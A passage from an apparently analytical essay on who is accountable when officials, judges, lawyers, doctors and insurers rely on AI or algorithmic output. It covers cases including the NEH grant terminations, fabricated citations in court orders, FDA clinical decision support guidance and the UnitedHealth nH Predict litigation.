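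The final ruling would probably have been the same even if ChatGPT had written coherent explanations and Fox had studied every one, because he would still have lacked authority and the government would still have been punishing a viewpoint. McMahon did not forbid officials to use AI. A chair who used ChatGPT to summarise applications, then read them and cancelled a few grants for breach of their terms, would be in a very different position.

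The government argued that any discrimination in the labels was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations. Fox had picked the tool, written the question and used the answers, so ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and its classifications were the government's own. McMahon therefore found that people had made the decision but lacked the power to do so.

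She separates responsibility for a decision from its validity. DOGE adopted ChatGPT's explanations without checking them, which made the government answerable for them but did not make them good reasons. It makes sense to require much less for blame than for a valid decision, because if an agency could avoid liability by not reading its software's output, careless agencies would be better off than careful ones.

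McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify every affected grant holder, but did not order it to pay out the money. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists the equal protection question among those before the federal appeal court in New York. The appeal judges could reverse McMahon on the law without changing the account of how Fox and Cavanaugh worked, most of which comes from their own testimony.

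### When an unread letter is not a decision

Two courts had already disagreed about whether an automated output can be an official decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter from the tax office stating that a lump sum would settle a debt, including interest. An official had entered some details into a template system that generated the letter, but had not read it before it was sent. The taxpayer paid the sum, and the tax office then demanded more interest.

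Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act that expresses it. No official had concluded that the taxpayer did not have to pay the remaining interest, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now work, and that people who receive an official letter should be able to trust it.

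This is the premise of the personal-reasons view, and it helped the agency. If the same rule applied to disability benefits, it would help claimants whose refusals nobody had read, because they could say their claims were still undecided, but those whose approvals nobody had read could lose the money. Kerr's position is fairer to people who cannot see what happens inside the agency, although it means an agency must sometimes honour a mistake.

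In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a position closer to Kerr's. Software had allocated teaching posts across the country, sending some teachers far from home with no intelligible reason. The judges treated the algorithm itself as an administrative act, so they required the administration to make knowable how it worked, including who had designed it, what data it used and how it set priorities. Courts also had to be able to review all of this. In a second ruling that December, the judges added that a human must be able to check the output and confirm or reject it.

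The Australian majority wanted to know what an official had concluded, while the Italian judges wanted the people affected to be able to find out how the system had reached its result. The Italian approach is more useful to someone who has lost, because a ruling that no decision exists leaves that person still waiting for one.

### Formulas that fell apart on inspection

Several American cases depended on whether anyone could check a score. In the Houston case that Coglianese and Lehr discuss, neither the teachers nor the school district could recalculate the teachers' ratings, and the district did not verify the scores its software supplier sent. Correcting a mistake for one teacher could also change the ratings of others. The district settled later in 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, so the case never produced a final judgment.

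Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to reveal it, claiming it was a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose it. Experts then found that the state had built the formula on a fraction of its data after discarding the rest as unreliable, a problem nobody could have discovered from a letter announcing one person's budget. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge held that the budgets were arbitrary enough to violate due process.

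Nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed until 2016, when the state gave the job to an algorithm. Many people lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order protecting several of them because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. The judges did not have to understand the algorithm to rule on notice, but an agency can fix a failure of notice by announcing the same algorithm properly.

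The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government did not have to tell people that they had been flagged, so they were unlikely to challenge the system themselves. Civil rights groups and a trade union were among those who brought a case against it. In 2020, a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was too opaque for anyone to verify.

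The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what courts can miss when they review decisions one at a time. Parents whom the tax authority wrongly pursued went to court, but for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over small errors. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A judge who saw only that one family was missing a receipt could not have known that a risk score had singled out that family, or that thousands of others were in the same position.

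### Which view the rulings support

The adoption view fits these results best, as long as adopting means more than signing. It explains why McDonald's signature was not enough, since he did not know how DOGE had produced the grounds and could not make DOGE keep a grant. It also fits the Italian requirement that a human be able to reject the output. None of these judges required the official with authority to write every sentence. *Pintarich* comes closest to the personal-reasons view, but even there the majority required an official to reach a conclusion, which an official can do without drafting the letter.

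The tested-system view has more limited support. The Houston, Idaho and Hague cases show that people need to be able to examine a system as a whole, and that an agency that cannot vouch for its software will struggle to defend its decisions. But no government in these cases offered strong test results and asked a judge to accept them in place of reasons, so the cases did not test the view's central claim.

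Canadian immigration rulings point towards the adequate-text view. Since 2018, visa officers have used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays many applications at once and helps them write refusal notes. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that AI had made the decision. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made it, using input assembled by software. He asked whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, regardless of whether AI had been used.

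That approach offers little to an applicant who received a plausible refusal but complains that nobody considered the application. Justice Brown could set that complaint aside because the evidence identified an officer as the decision-maker. The evidence at first identified McDonald as the decision-maker too.

### Finding out that an agency used AI

Later Canadian judges have asked applicants for clear evidence that a tool caused some unfairness in their own case. This is reasonable as a general rule, because otherwise any applicant could challenge a refusal merely because the office used software. But Canada's immigration department holds the evidence. An applicant sees a refusal letter and perhaps the officer's notes, and standard wording in the notes could come from a language model, a template or an officer who reuses old sentences. The department has also maintained that Chinook does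 not use AI or make decisions, so an applicant may have to establish what kind of tool it is before showing how it affected their case.

Other countries offer little authority on the point. The New Zealand judgment *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026) touches on automated records only as an aside, in an appeal that had become moot, so later courts need not follow it.

People can also use freedom of information law to find out whether officials are using AI, though it is slow. In December 2023 a British tax adviser, Tom Elsbury, asked HMRC whether the team that checks claims for research tax relief was using generative AI. HMRC eventually refused to confirm or deny that it held the information, arguing that an answer could help people to cheat, and the Information Commissioner supported the refusal. In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal overruled them both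 and ordered disclosure. It gave more weight than the Commissioner had to the damage secrecy does to taxpayers' trust, and it found little evidence for the risk of fraud.

Elsbury waited more than a year and a half for that order, which concerned a team's general practice. A taxpayer whose claim was rejected would still have to find out whether a caseworker had used AI on it, and by then the deadline for an appeal might have passed.

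The NEH plaintiffs succeeded because they had advantages that few applicants share. The plaintiffs included national associations with experienced lawyers, and so many people had received nearly identical letters that a mass decision was obvious. They still needed about eight months of litigation and several court orders to obtain the documents about ChatGPT. They also complained that officials had failed to preserve messages on Signal, a private messaging app. McMahon refused to penalise the government because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss harmed their case or that anyone had intended to deprive them of the evidence.

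Someone refused a disability benefit has only the refusal letter and usually no lawyer. They would have to know to ask for the prompts and the computer log before the agency deletes them.

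## Judges and lawyers who signed AI text

Unchecked AI text is easier to find in court papers than in benefit letters, because court papers cite cases and the other side has a reason to look them up. Opposing lawyers and reporters have exposed invented cases in lawyers' briefs and judges' orders. A court must then choose between correcting the text, deciding the matter again and penalising whoever signed it.

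### A Mississippi order with invented parties

House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law of 2025, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, professors, students and parents challenged it in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. On 20 July 2025 a federal district judge, Henry Wingate, blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, a short-term measure that holds until a judge can consider the matter properly. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, the order contained:

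- 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case;
- two officials listed as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them;
- four phrases attributed to the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it;
- a statement, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law;
- declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and "may not even exist".

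The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate removed the order from the docket, the court's public list of filings, and substituted a corrected one. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that the replacement was stamped as filed on 20 July, although Wingate had signed it on 22 July. The state asked him to restore the original to the docket alongside the new version. He refused, relying on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights. The rule is poorly suited to errors such as naming a witness who may not exist.

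Wingate explained himself only in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask whether AI was involved. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket". He said that someone had then posted the early draft by mistake, before the usual checks, and that he had removed it from view so that nobody would cite it. He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning. He added that a second clerk would now review every draft, and that staff would print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it.

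This last check would have caught a mistake in the corrected order, which cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeal ruling. No such case exists. Mississippi Today had tried and failed to find it and had raised the problem, but Wingate's letter three months later did not mention it.

### A new judge

Wingate had meanwhile granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling, and the state appealed. At the hearing in August 2026, the educators' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the errors were serious but argued that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). But one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Law360, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With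 AI Errors Can't Stand*).

Their underlying disagreement was about who has to prove what. If the losing side must show that false text changed the outcome, it will almost never succeed, because it cannot see how the judge reached the conclusion. Setting the order aside unless someone can rule out an effect would overturn some sound decisions. The second rule still seems fairer, since the judge's chambers hold any evidence of how the text was written.

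On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, set aside the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and the orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

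Appeal courts rarely replace a judge. The Fifth Circuit uses two tests, and the panel found the case met both. The first is based on whether the judge could put earlier views aside, whether a change would protect the appearance of justice, and how much work it would duplicate. The second is whether an objective observer would doubt the judge's impartiality. Neither test directly concerns who wrote the reasons or whether the judge had thought about them.

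The ruling's significance is easy to overstate. Only one colleague joined Smith's opinion in full, while Judge Catharina Haynes joined just the final paragraph, which gives the outcome. The panel also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so it might have rejected the injunction anyway. His handling of the first order probably counted against him as well. Correcting reasons is a normal part of judging, but Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and an appeal court has to be able to read the reasons it reviews. The panel was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

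The remedy did the most harm to the teachers and students, who had done nothing wrong. They have lost their protection, at least for now, because Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. Their next judge will start with ten pages of instructions from the panel on how to read the law.

### New reasons for the same result

Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in the same week as Wingate. In that opinion, dated 30 June 2025, he had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The company's lawyer wrote to him listing misstated case outcomes and fake quotations, some attributed to the defendants. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the company was not asking him to reconsider. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

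Neals (2025) later told the courts' administrators that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against the policies of both his chambers and the intern's law school. His own policy had been only verbal, and he had now put it in writing. His account of the failure closely matches Wingate's, and the two letters share an almost identical sentence about a draft that should never have reached the docket. Both chambers had a review procedure, but a draft could be made public without going through it.

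In late August, Neals filed a corrected opinion and again declined to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Nobody outside his chambers can tell whether he reconsidered the whole motion or only corrected the reasons for a conclusion he had already announced. If he only corrected the reasons, the new opinion is close to an after-the-fact justification, which the *Chenery* rule forbids for agencies but not for judges. A new judge would have removed the doubt, but would have had to start again in a case that neither side wanted to reopen.

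In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and defended it on appeal with a brief containing 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500.

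The Georgia order shows that a judge's signature on the winning side's draft can guarantee very little. The judge was supposed to check the partisan draft and could have stopped it by looking up two citations. The appeal judges fined only the lawyer.

### Suing the judge

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, alleging that she had issued a ruling written wholly by AI "without any discretionary human thought". Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The litigant argued that a judge who delegates the whole decision has not performed a judicial act. This argument uses the personal-reasons view as a basis for liability.

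Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case in August 2026, holding that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that this ruling concerned a case before the judge who issued it. Immunity exists so that judges can decide without fear of the losing party, and it would be odd if it covered malicious judges but not lazy ones. Navarro did not find that the allegation was true or that such a ruling would be valid. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out in Reason that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. But an appeal helps only a litigant who can show that something was wrong with the ruling.

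### What judges may use AI for

The American federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals withdrew his opinion. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Grassley, the guidance allows judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI tools. They should not delegate core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and should take extreme care with novel legal questions. They should also verify all output independently and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Whoever uses a tool, or approves its use, is accountable for the resulting work.

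These are recommendations, and each court may decide which tasks its approved tools can be used for. The letter mentions no general ban on drafting with AI, whereas Quebec's guidelines advise judges against using AI for any part of the analysis that justifies a decision. Firmer American rules look unlikely soon. In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's project to write AI rules, partly because they could not agree on how to define AI.

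British judges work from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, explains that judges may find AI useful for condensing long texts and for administrative work, but that the guidance warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The tax judge in *VP Evans* kept roughly within these limits. On 9 October 2026, the senior judiciary restated its position in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, promising a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decisions and never replaces them.

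When the guidance came out, Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, stressed judges' personal responsibility "for all material produced in their name" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). This makes judges answerable for their judgments but doesn't specify how closely they must read a draft before signing it. A judge who skims an accurate summary has broken no rule that an outsider could enforce.

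### A lawyer's signature as a certificate

Lawyers have a more precise duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every written motion and pleading in a federal civil case. By presenting the document to the court, the lawyer certifies, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances, that:

- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law;
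- the factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation.

A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for having checked it as well as for its contents. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the signer must do this checking personally and cannot leave it to a trusted colleague. A later amendment to the rule normally makes the law firm liable too, but the signer stays responsible. A judge may penalize a lawyer who breaches the rule, but only as much as is needed to deter others from doing the same.

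In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known AI case, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief. He was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading the cases it cited. Seven of them did not exist, according to a later Fifth Circuit ruling that imposed a $2,500 sanction over AI-fabricated citations in a separate case. The judge in *Mata* fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they kept defending the cases after the other side questioned them. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

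The appeal court that imposed the $2,500 sanction did not sanction Wingate. Rule 11 binds lawyers and litigants, and complaints about federal judges go through a separate disciplinary system. The difference is defensible because an appeal court can at least reverse a judge's ruling, but it means that judges, who have the most power over the result, have the least definite duty to check the text they sign.

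The American Bar Association (ABA), which writes the model for most states' conduct rules, advised lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that how much they must check generative AI's output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool for summarising contracts might need to verify less than one who asks a general chatbot for precedents, but no lawyer may hand over professional judgement. Partners and supervisors must set clear policies and train their staff. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes prompting a tool for a draft may charge for that time and for reviewing the result, but not for the hours the drafting would once have taken. This removes one reason for lawyers to pretend they wrote the AI's text, though clients who pay by the hour also pay for careful review and may press for less of it.

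### The English cases

English courts have no equivalent of Rule 11, but they supervise the lawyers who appear before them and can refer them to their regulators. In June 2025 the High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the first, a trainee barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five non-existent cases. She denied using AI but could not explain where the cases came from. In the second, a businessman was claiming £89 million from a bank, and 18 of the 45 authorities his side had cited did not exist. He had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it.

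The judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on a client for the accuracy of legal research. They found that the trainee's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, but decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were doubts about her supervision. They referred her and the solicitors to their regulators. They also listed what courts can do in such cases, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the most serious, referral to the police.

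The judges in *Ayinde* also wanted heads of chambers and managing partners, even if they sign nothing themselves, to take practical steps to prevent false citations, and warned that courts would in future ask whether they had done so. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, has since applied this approach. In 2025 it referred a barrister to his regulator after he cited an invented ruling in an asylum case, and in 2026 it dealt with supervisors who had not checked what their staff filed. Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* notes that the judges' own guidance likewise makes all legal representatives responsible for the accuracy of what they put before a court.

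Penalties suit false citations better than they would suit most refusal letters. A false citation is easy to prove, the lawyer could have avoided it in minutes, and a fine costs the lawyer money without taking anything from the client. But a fine doesn't help an opponent who has already lost on the basis of an invented case, such as the wife in Georgia, who needed a new decision.

### Accurate text that nobody weighed

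Almost every case so far has been about false content. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and by November 2025 it listed more than 500. The count is a poor measure of how often lawyers or judges sign AI text they have not read, because it leaves out unread text that was accurate or whose errors nobody noticed.

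Before language models existed, American courts had already disagreed about whether lawyers can be punished for signing a well-founded complaint without adequately checking it. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), two lawyers had signed near-copies of another firm's complaint after very little inquiry of their own. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld sanctions against them under Rule 11, reasoning that inadequate inquiry is punishable even if the complaint turns out to be well founded. Two years later, in *In re Keegan Management*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a judge may not punish a lawyer for failing to investigate a well-founded complaint.

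Under *Garr*, a lawyer who signs an AI brief without reading it breaks the rule even if the brief is entirely sound, whereas under *Keegan* courts judge the brief by its text. *Garr* fits the wording of the rule better, because the lawyer certifies an inquiry that never took place. *Keegan* is easier to apply, and courts don't have to investigate how lawyers prepared documents that harmed nobody. This old disagreement will matter more as AI tools stop inventing cases, because false citations will no longer reveal careless signers.

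*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how hard it is to prove that an arbitrator left a decision to AI. LaPaglia, a customer of Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, had brought claims against the company in arbitration and lost. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by leaving the decision to AI. Federal law allows annulment on very few grounds, and an ordinary mistake of law or fact is not one of them.

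LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. The arbitrator had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write a short article, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over the end-of-year holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the award contained false statements that were not in the record. His lawyers' staff also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written, and got the reply that it probably did.

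That last item deserves almost no weight, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI text. The anecdote shows only that the arbitrator knew how to use the tool, and people often work quickly before a holiday. If LaPaglia is right about the untrue facts, they are the most useful evidence, but human arbitrators also get facts wrong. In the Quebec arbitration, the judge inferred from five invented sources that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. Without similar evidence, LaPaglia would need the arbitrator's prompts and drafts, and courts are usually reluctant to make arbitrators explain how they reached an award.

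## Medicine: whether accuracy can excuse a missing reason

London argues that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. But a patient who accepts that nobody knows exactly how lithium works may still ask why the doctor recommends it for them. The doctor owes that patient a different explanation from the one they owe a colleague who takes over the case, and an insurer owes another kind to someone whose treatment it refuses to cover.

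### The patient, the colleague and the denial letter

The model case on informed consent is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. When the mother is diabetic, there is a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because the baby usually comes to no serious harm and because the obstetrician thought most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left the baby with cerebral palsy.

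The judges held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. A doctor cannot satisfy the duty by reciting technical details or routinely collecting a signature on a consent form.

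An accurate prediction doesn't satisfy this duty. Even if software had correctly predicted that a vaginal birth would probably go well, Montgomery would still have had to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. But the duty doesn't require doctors to explain how they reached a recommendation, so a doctor who relies on a tested tool that nobody can explain could still satisfy it by setting out the risks and alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court let doctors leave out alternatives they consider clinically unreasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. A tool that lists only some treatments could therefore narrow the patient's choice before the doctor and patient talk, unless the doctor notices what is missing.

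Clinicians rely on the reasons their colleagues record in a patient's notes. If a patient develops a new fever after someone stopped their antibiotics, the night doctor needs to know whether the infection had cleared or the patient had reacted badly to the drug, because the right response depends on the reason. The doctor cannot infer that reason from the accuracy of the software that recommended stopping the antibiotics.

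The denial letter is the closest medical equivalent of the benefit refusal. US federal rules for employers' health plans require the letter to give the specific reasons for the refusal and the plan terms on which it is based. If the plan refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, the letter must also explain the clinical judgement or offer an explanation free of charge.

### Software whose basis a doctor can check

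American law treats a checkable basis for recommendations as a reason to regulate clinicians' software more lightly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but since 2016 a statute has exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision or recommend options. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

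The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency applies these criteria. To meet the last one, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional:

- what the software is for, and which users and patients it suits;
- what data it needs, and of what quality;
- in plain language, how they built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results;
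- for each patient, the relevant facts and any missing or unexpected data.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and published summary results, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its advice. It still fails the FDA's criterion because good average results do not let a doctor review the basis for a recommendation about one patient. Doctors cannot tell which information the tool took from the patient's record, whether the developers kept their training and test data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

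The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance required a list of options. According to Covington, a law firm, the agency still reads the statute the same way but will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A tool could then recommend a single antibiotic, for example. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should judge when only one option is appropriate. The change is still sensible, because listing treatments that nobody should choose would not help a doctor review the right one.

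The FDA is less lenient with urgent software. It would not regulate a tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device, because a doctor would be unlikely to have time to check the basis for the prediction. The FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is thin evidence, and clinical trials of AI advice offer better evidence. But the FDA's point about time doesn't depend on automation bias, since doctors can't review a basis they have no time to read. The rules on meaningful human involvement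 mostly don't consider whether the reviewer has enough time.

The exemption depends on what the maker intends and discloses, so the software remains exempt even if a doctor never opens the explanation. The guidance also barely addresses language models. Covington points out that it doesn't explain how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. A chatbot could easily give a plain-language basis for its output, but that might not be the real basis.

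### Devices that are tested instead

Software that fails these criteria can still reach patients, but the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year. The clinic can use this result without a doctor's interpretation of the image or an explanation from the software.

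The missing reason does little harm to patients whom the software refers, because a specialist will look at the retina and can explain what is there. It matters more for the 13% of diseased patients whom the software misses, who go home with a reassuring result and no stated reason to question. Testing can justify accepting that risk if many diabetics would otherwise never get an eye examination.

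Many other devices have less evidence behind them. Most AI devices reach the American market after the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

For tools that don't analyse images or signals, the law treats a reviewable basis and FDA oversight as alternatives. This is a reasonable division of effort, though a tool with a clear but mistaken basis may never face the FDA's tests. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies, for example, had a basis that their colleagues could review, but it was mistaken.

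### Who answers for the advice

Professional bodies give less weight to accuracy than the device rules do. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. The guidance holds doctors responsible for any decision they make with AI and advises them to be ready to give a rationale when they follow an AI recommendation. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

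The same guidance asks doctors who depart from an AI recommendation to document their reasons, while doctors who agree with the AI need only be prepared to explain theirs. The difference is small for one patient, but it resembles the one in Nevada's plan for its benefit referees, under which agreeing with the software was always less work.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, applies its ordinary standards on consent, records and competence to doctors who use AI, and they remain responsible for their decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' association in the United States, has focused more on the tools. In 2025 it called for clinical AI to come with explanations that doctors can interpret and act on, and for an independent body, rather than the developer, to decide whether a tool meets that standard. The AMA also argues that developers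 of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail. This would help keep doctors from becoming the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's signature

Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a clinician signing each one. The state relaxed its usual rules for the trial, which covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The plan required doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone in that class. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI, which gives an injured patient someone to claim against.

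The company cited a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases in which its system's treatment plans matched the doctors' in about 99%. This is weak support for the pilot, because matching the doctors' plans doesn't prove the system's plans were right, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

The pilot is a modest exception to the need for a reason, because the AI only extends a prescription that a doctor has already justified and, if *Montgomery*'s standard was met, explained to the patient. The doctor's reason may no longer apply, for example if the patient has since developed kidney disease. But an AI that asks patients about such changes and refers doubtful cases to a doctor may well do better than a clinic that renews prescriptions automatically.

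### UnitedHealth and the promise of a doctor's decision

Patients have most to lose from insurers' use of AI when it leads to a refusal. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people.

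The dispute concerns nH Predict, a scoring system that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care they will need after leaving hospital. The patients allege that UnitedHealth used the system's estimates in place of doctors' decisions, threatened to fire staff who departed from them, and knew the estimates were unreliable. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, says the news site STAT reported a company target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and that only its medical directors decide on coverage. No court has yet decided who is right.

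The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which is very weak evidence about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some succeed because their doctor sends in missing paperwork. Potter's figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023 are more useful. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Reviewers therefore reversed roughly one denial in ten, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

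In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim had to assume the allegations were true and decide whether they could support a claim. In February, he dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare rules displace state law on how plans make coverage decisions. These included claims under state laws requiring insurers to assess insurance claims by reasonable standards. Two contract claims survived because the plan documents had promised that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and a court could decide whether the company had kept that promise without deciding whether any refusal was medically reasonable.

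The case therefore depends on who decided. A patient could win even if the refusal was correct, and the quality of the denial letters may hardly matter. This is close to the personal-reasons view, but it is based on wording the insurer chose. A company that removed that wording from future plans might avoid this kind of claim.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the patients records of how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, how the company's AI review board supervised it, and how managers assessed and disciplined the staff who recommended care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). She refused them the source code and the underlying data. That division is sensible in a case about who decided, because the code might show how the tool arrived at its estimate, but only the staff records can show whether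 a doctor was free to ignore it. Elkins also cited a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using the tool and the subsidiary behind it in 2019. That makes the allegations more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the software made the decisions.

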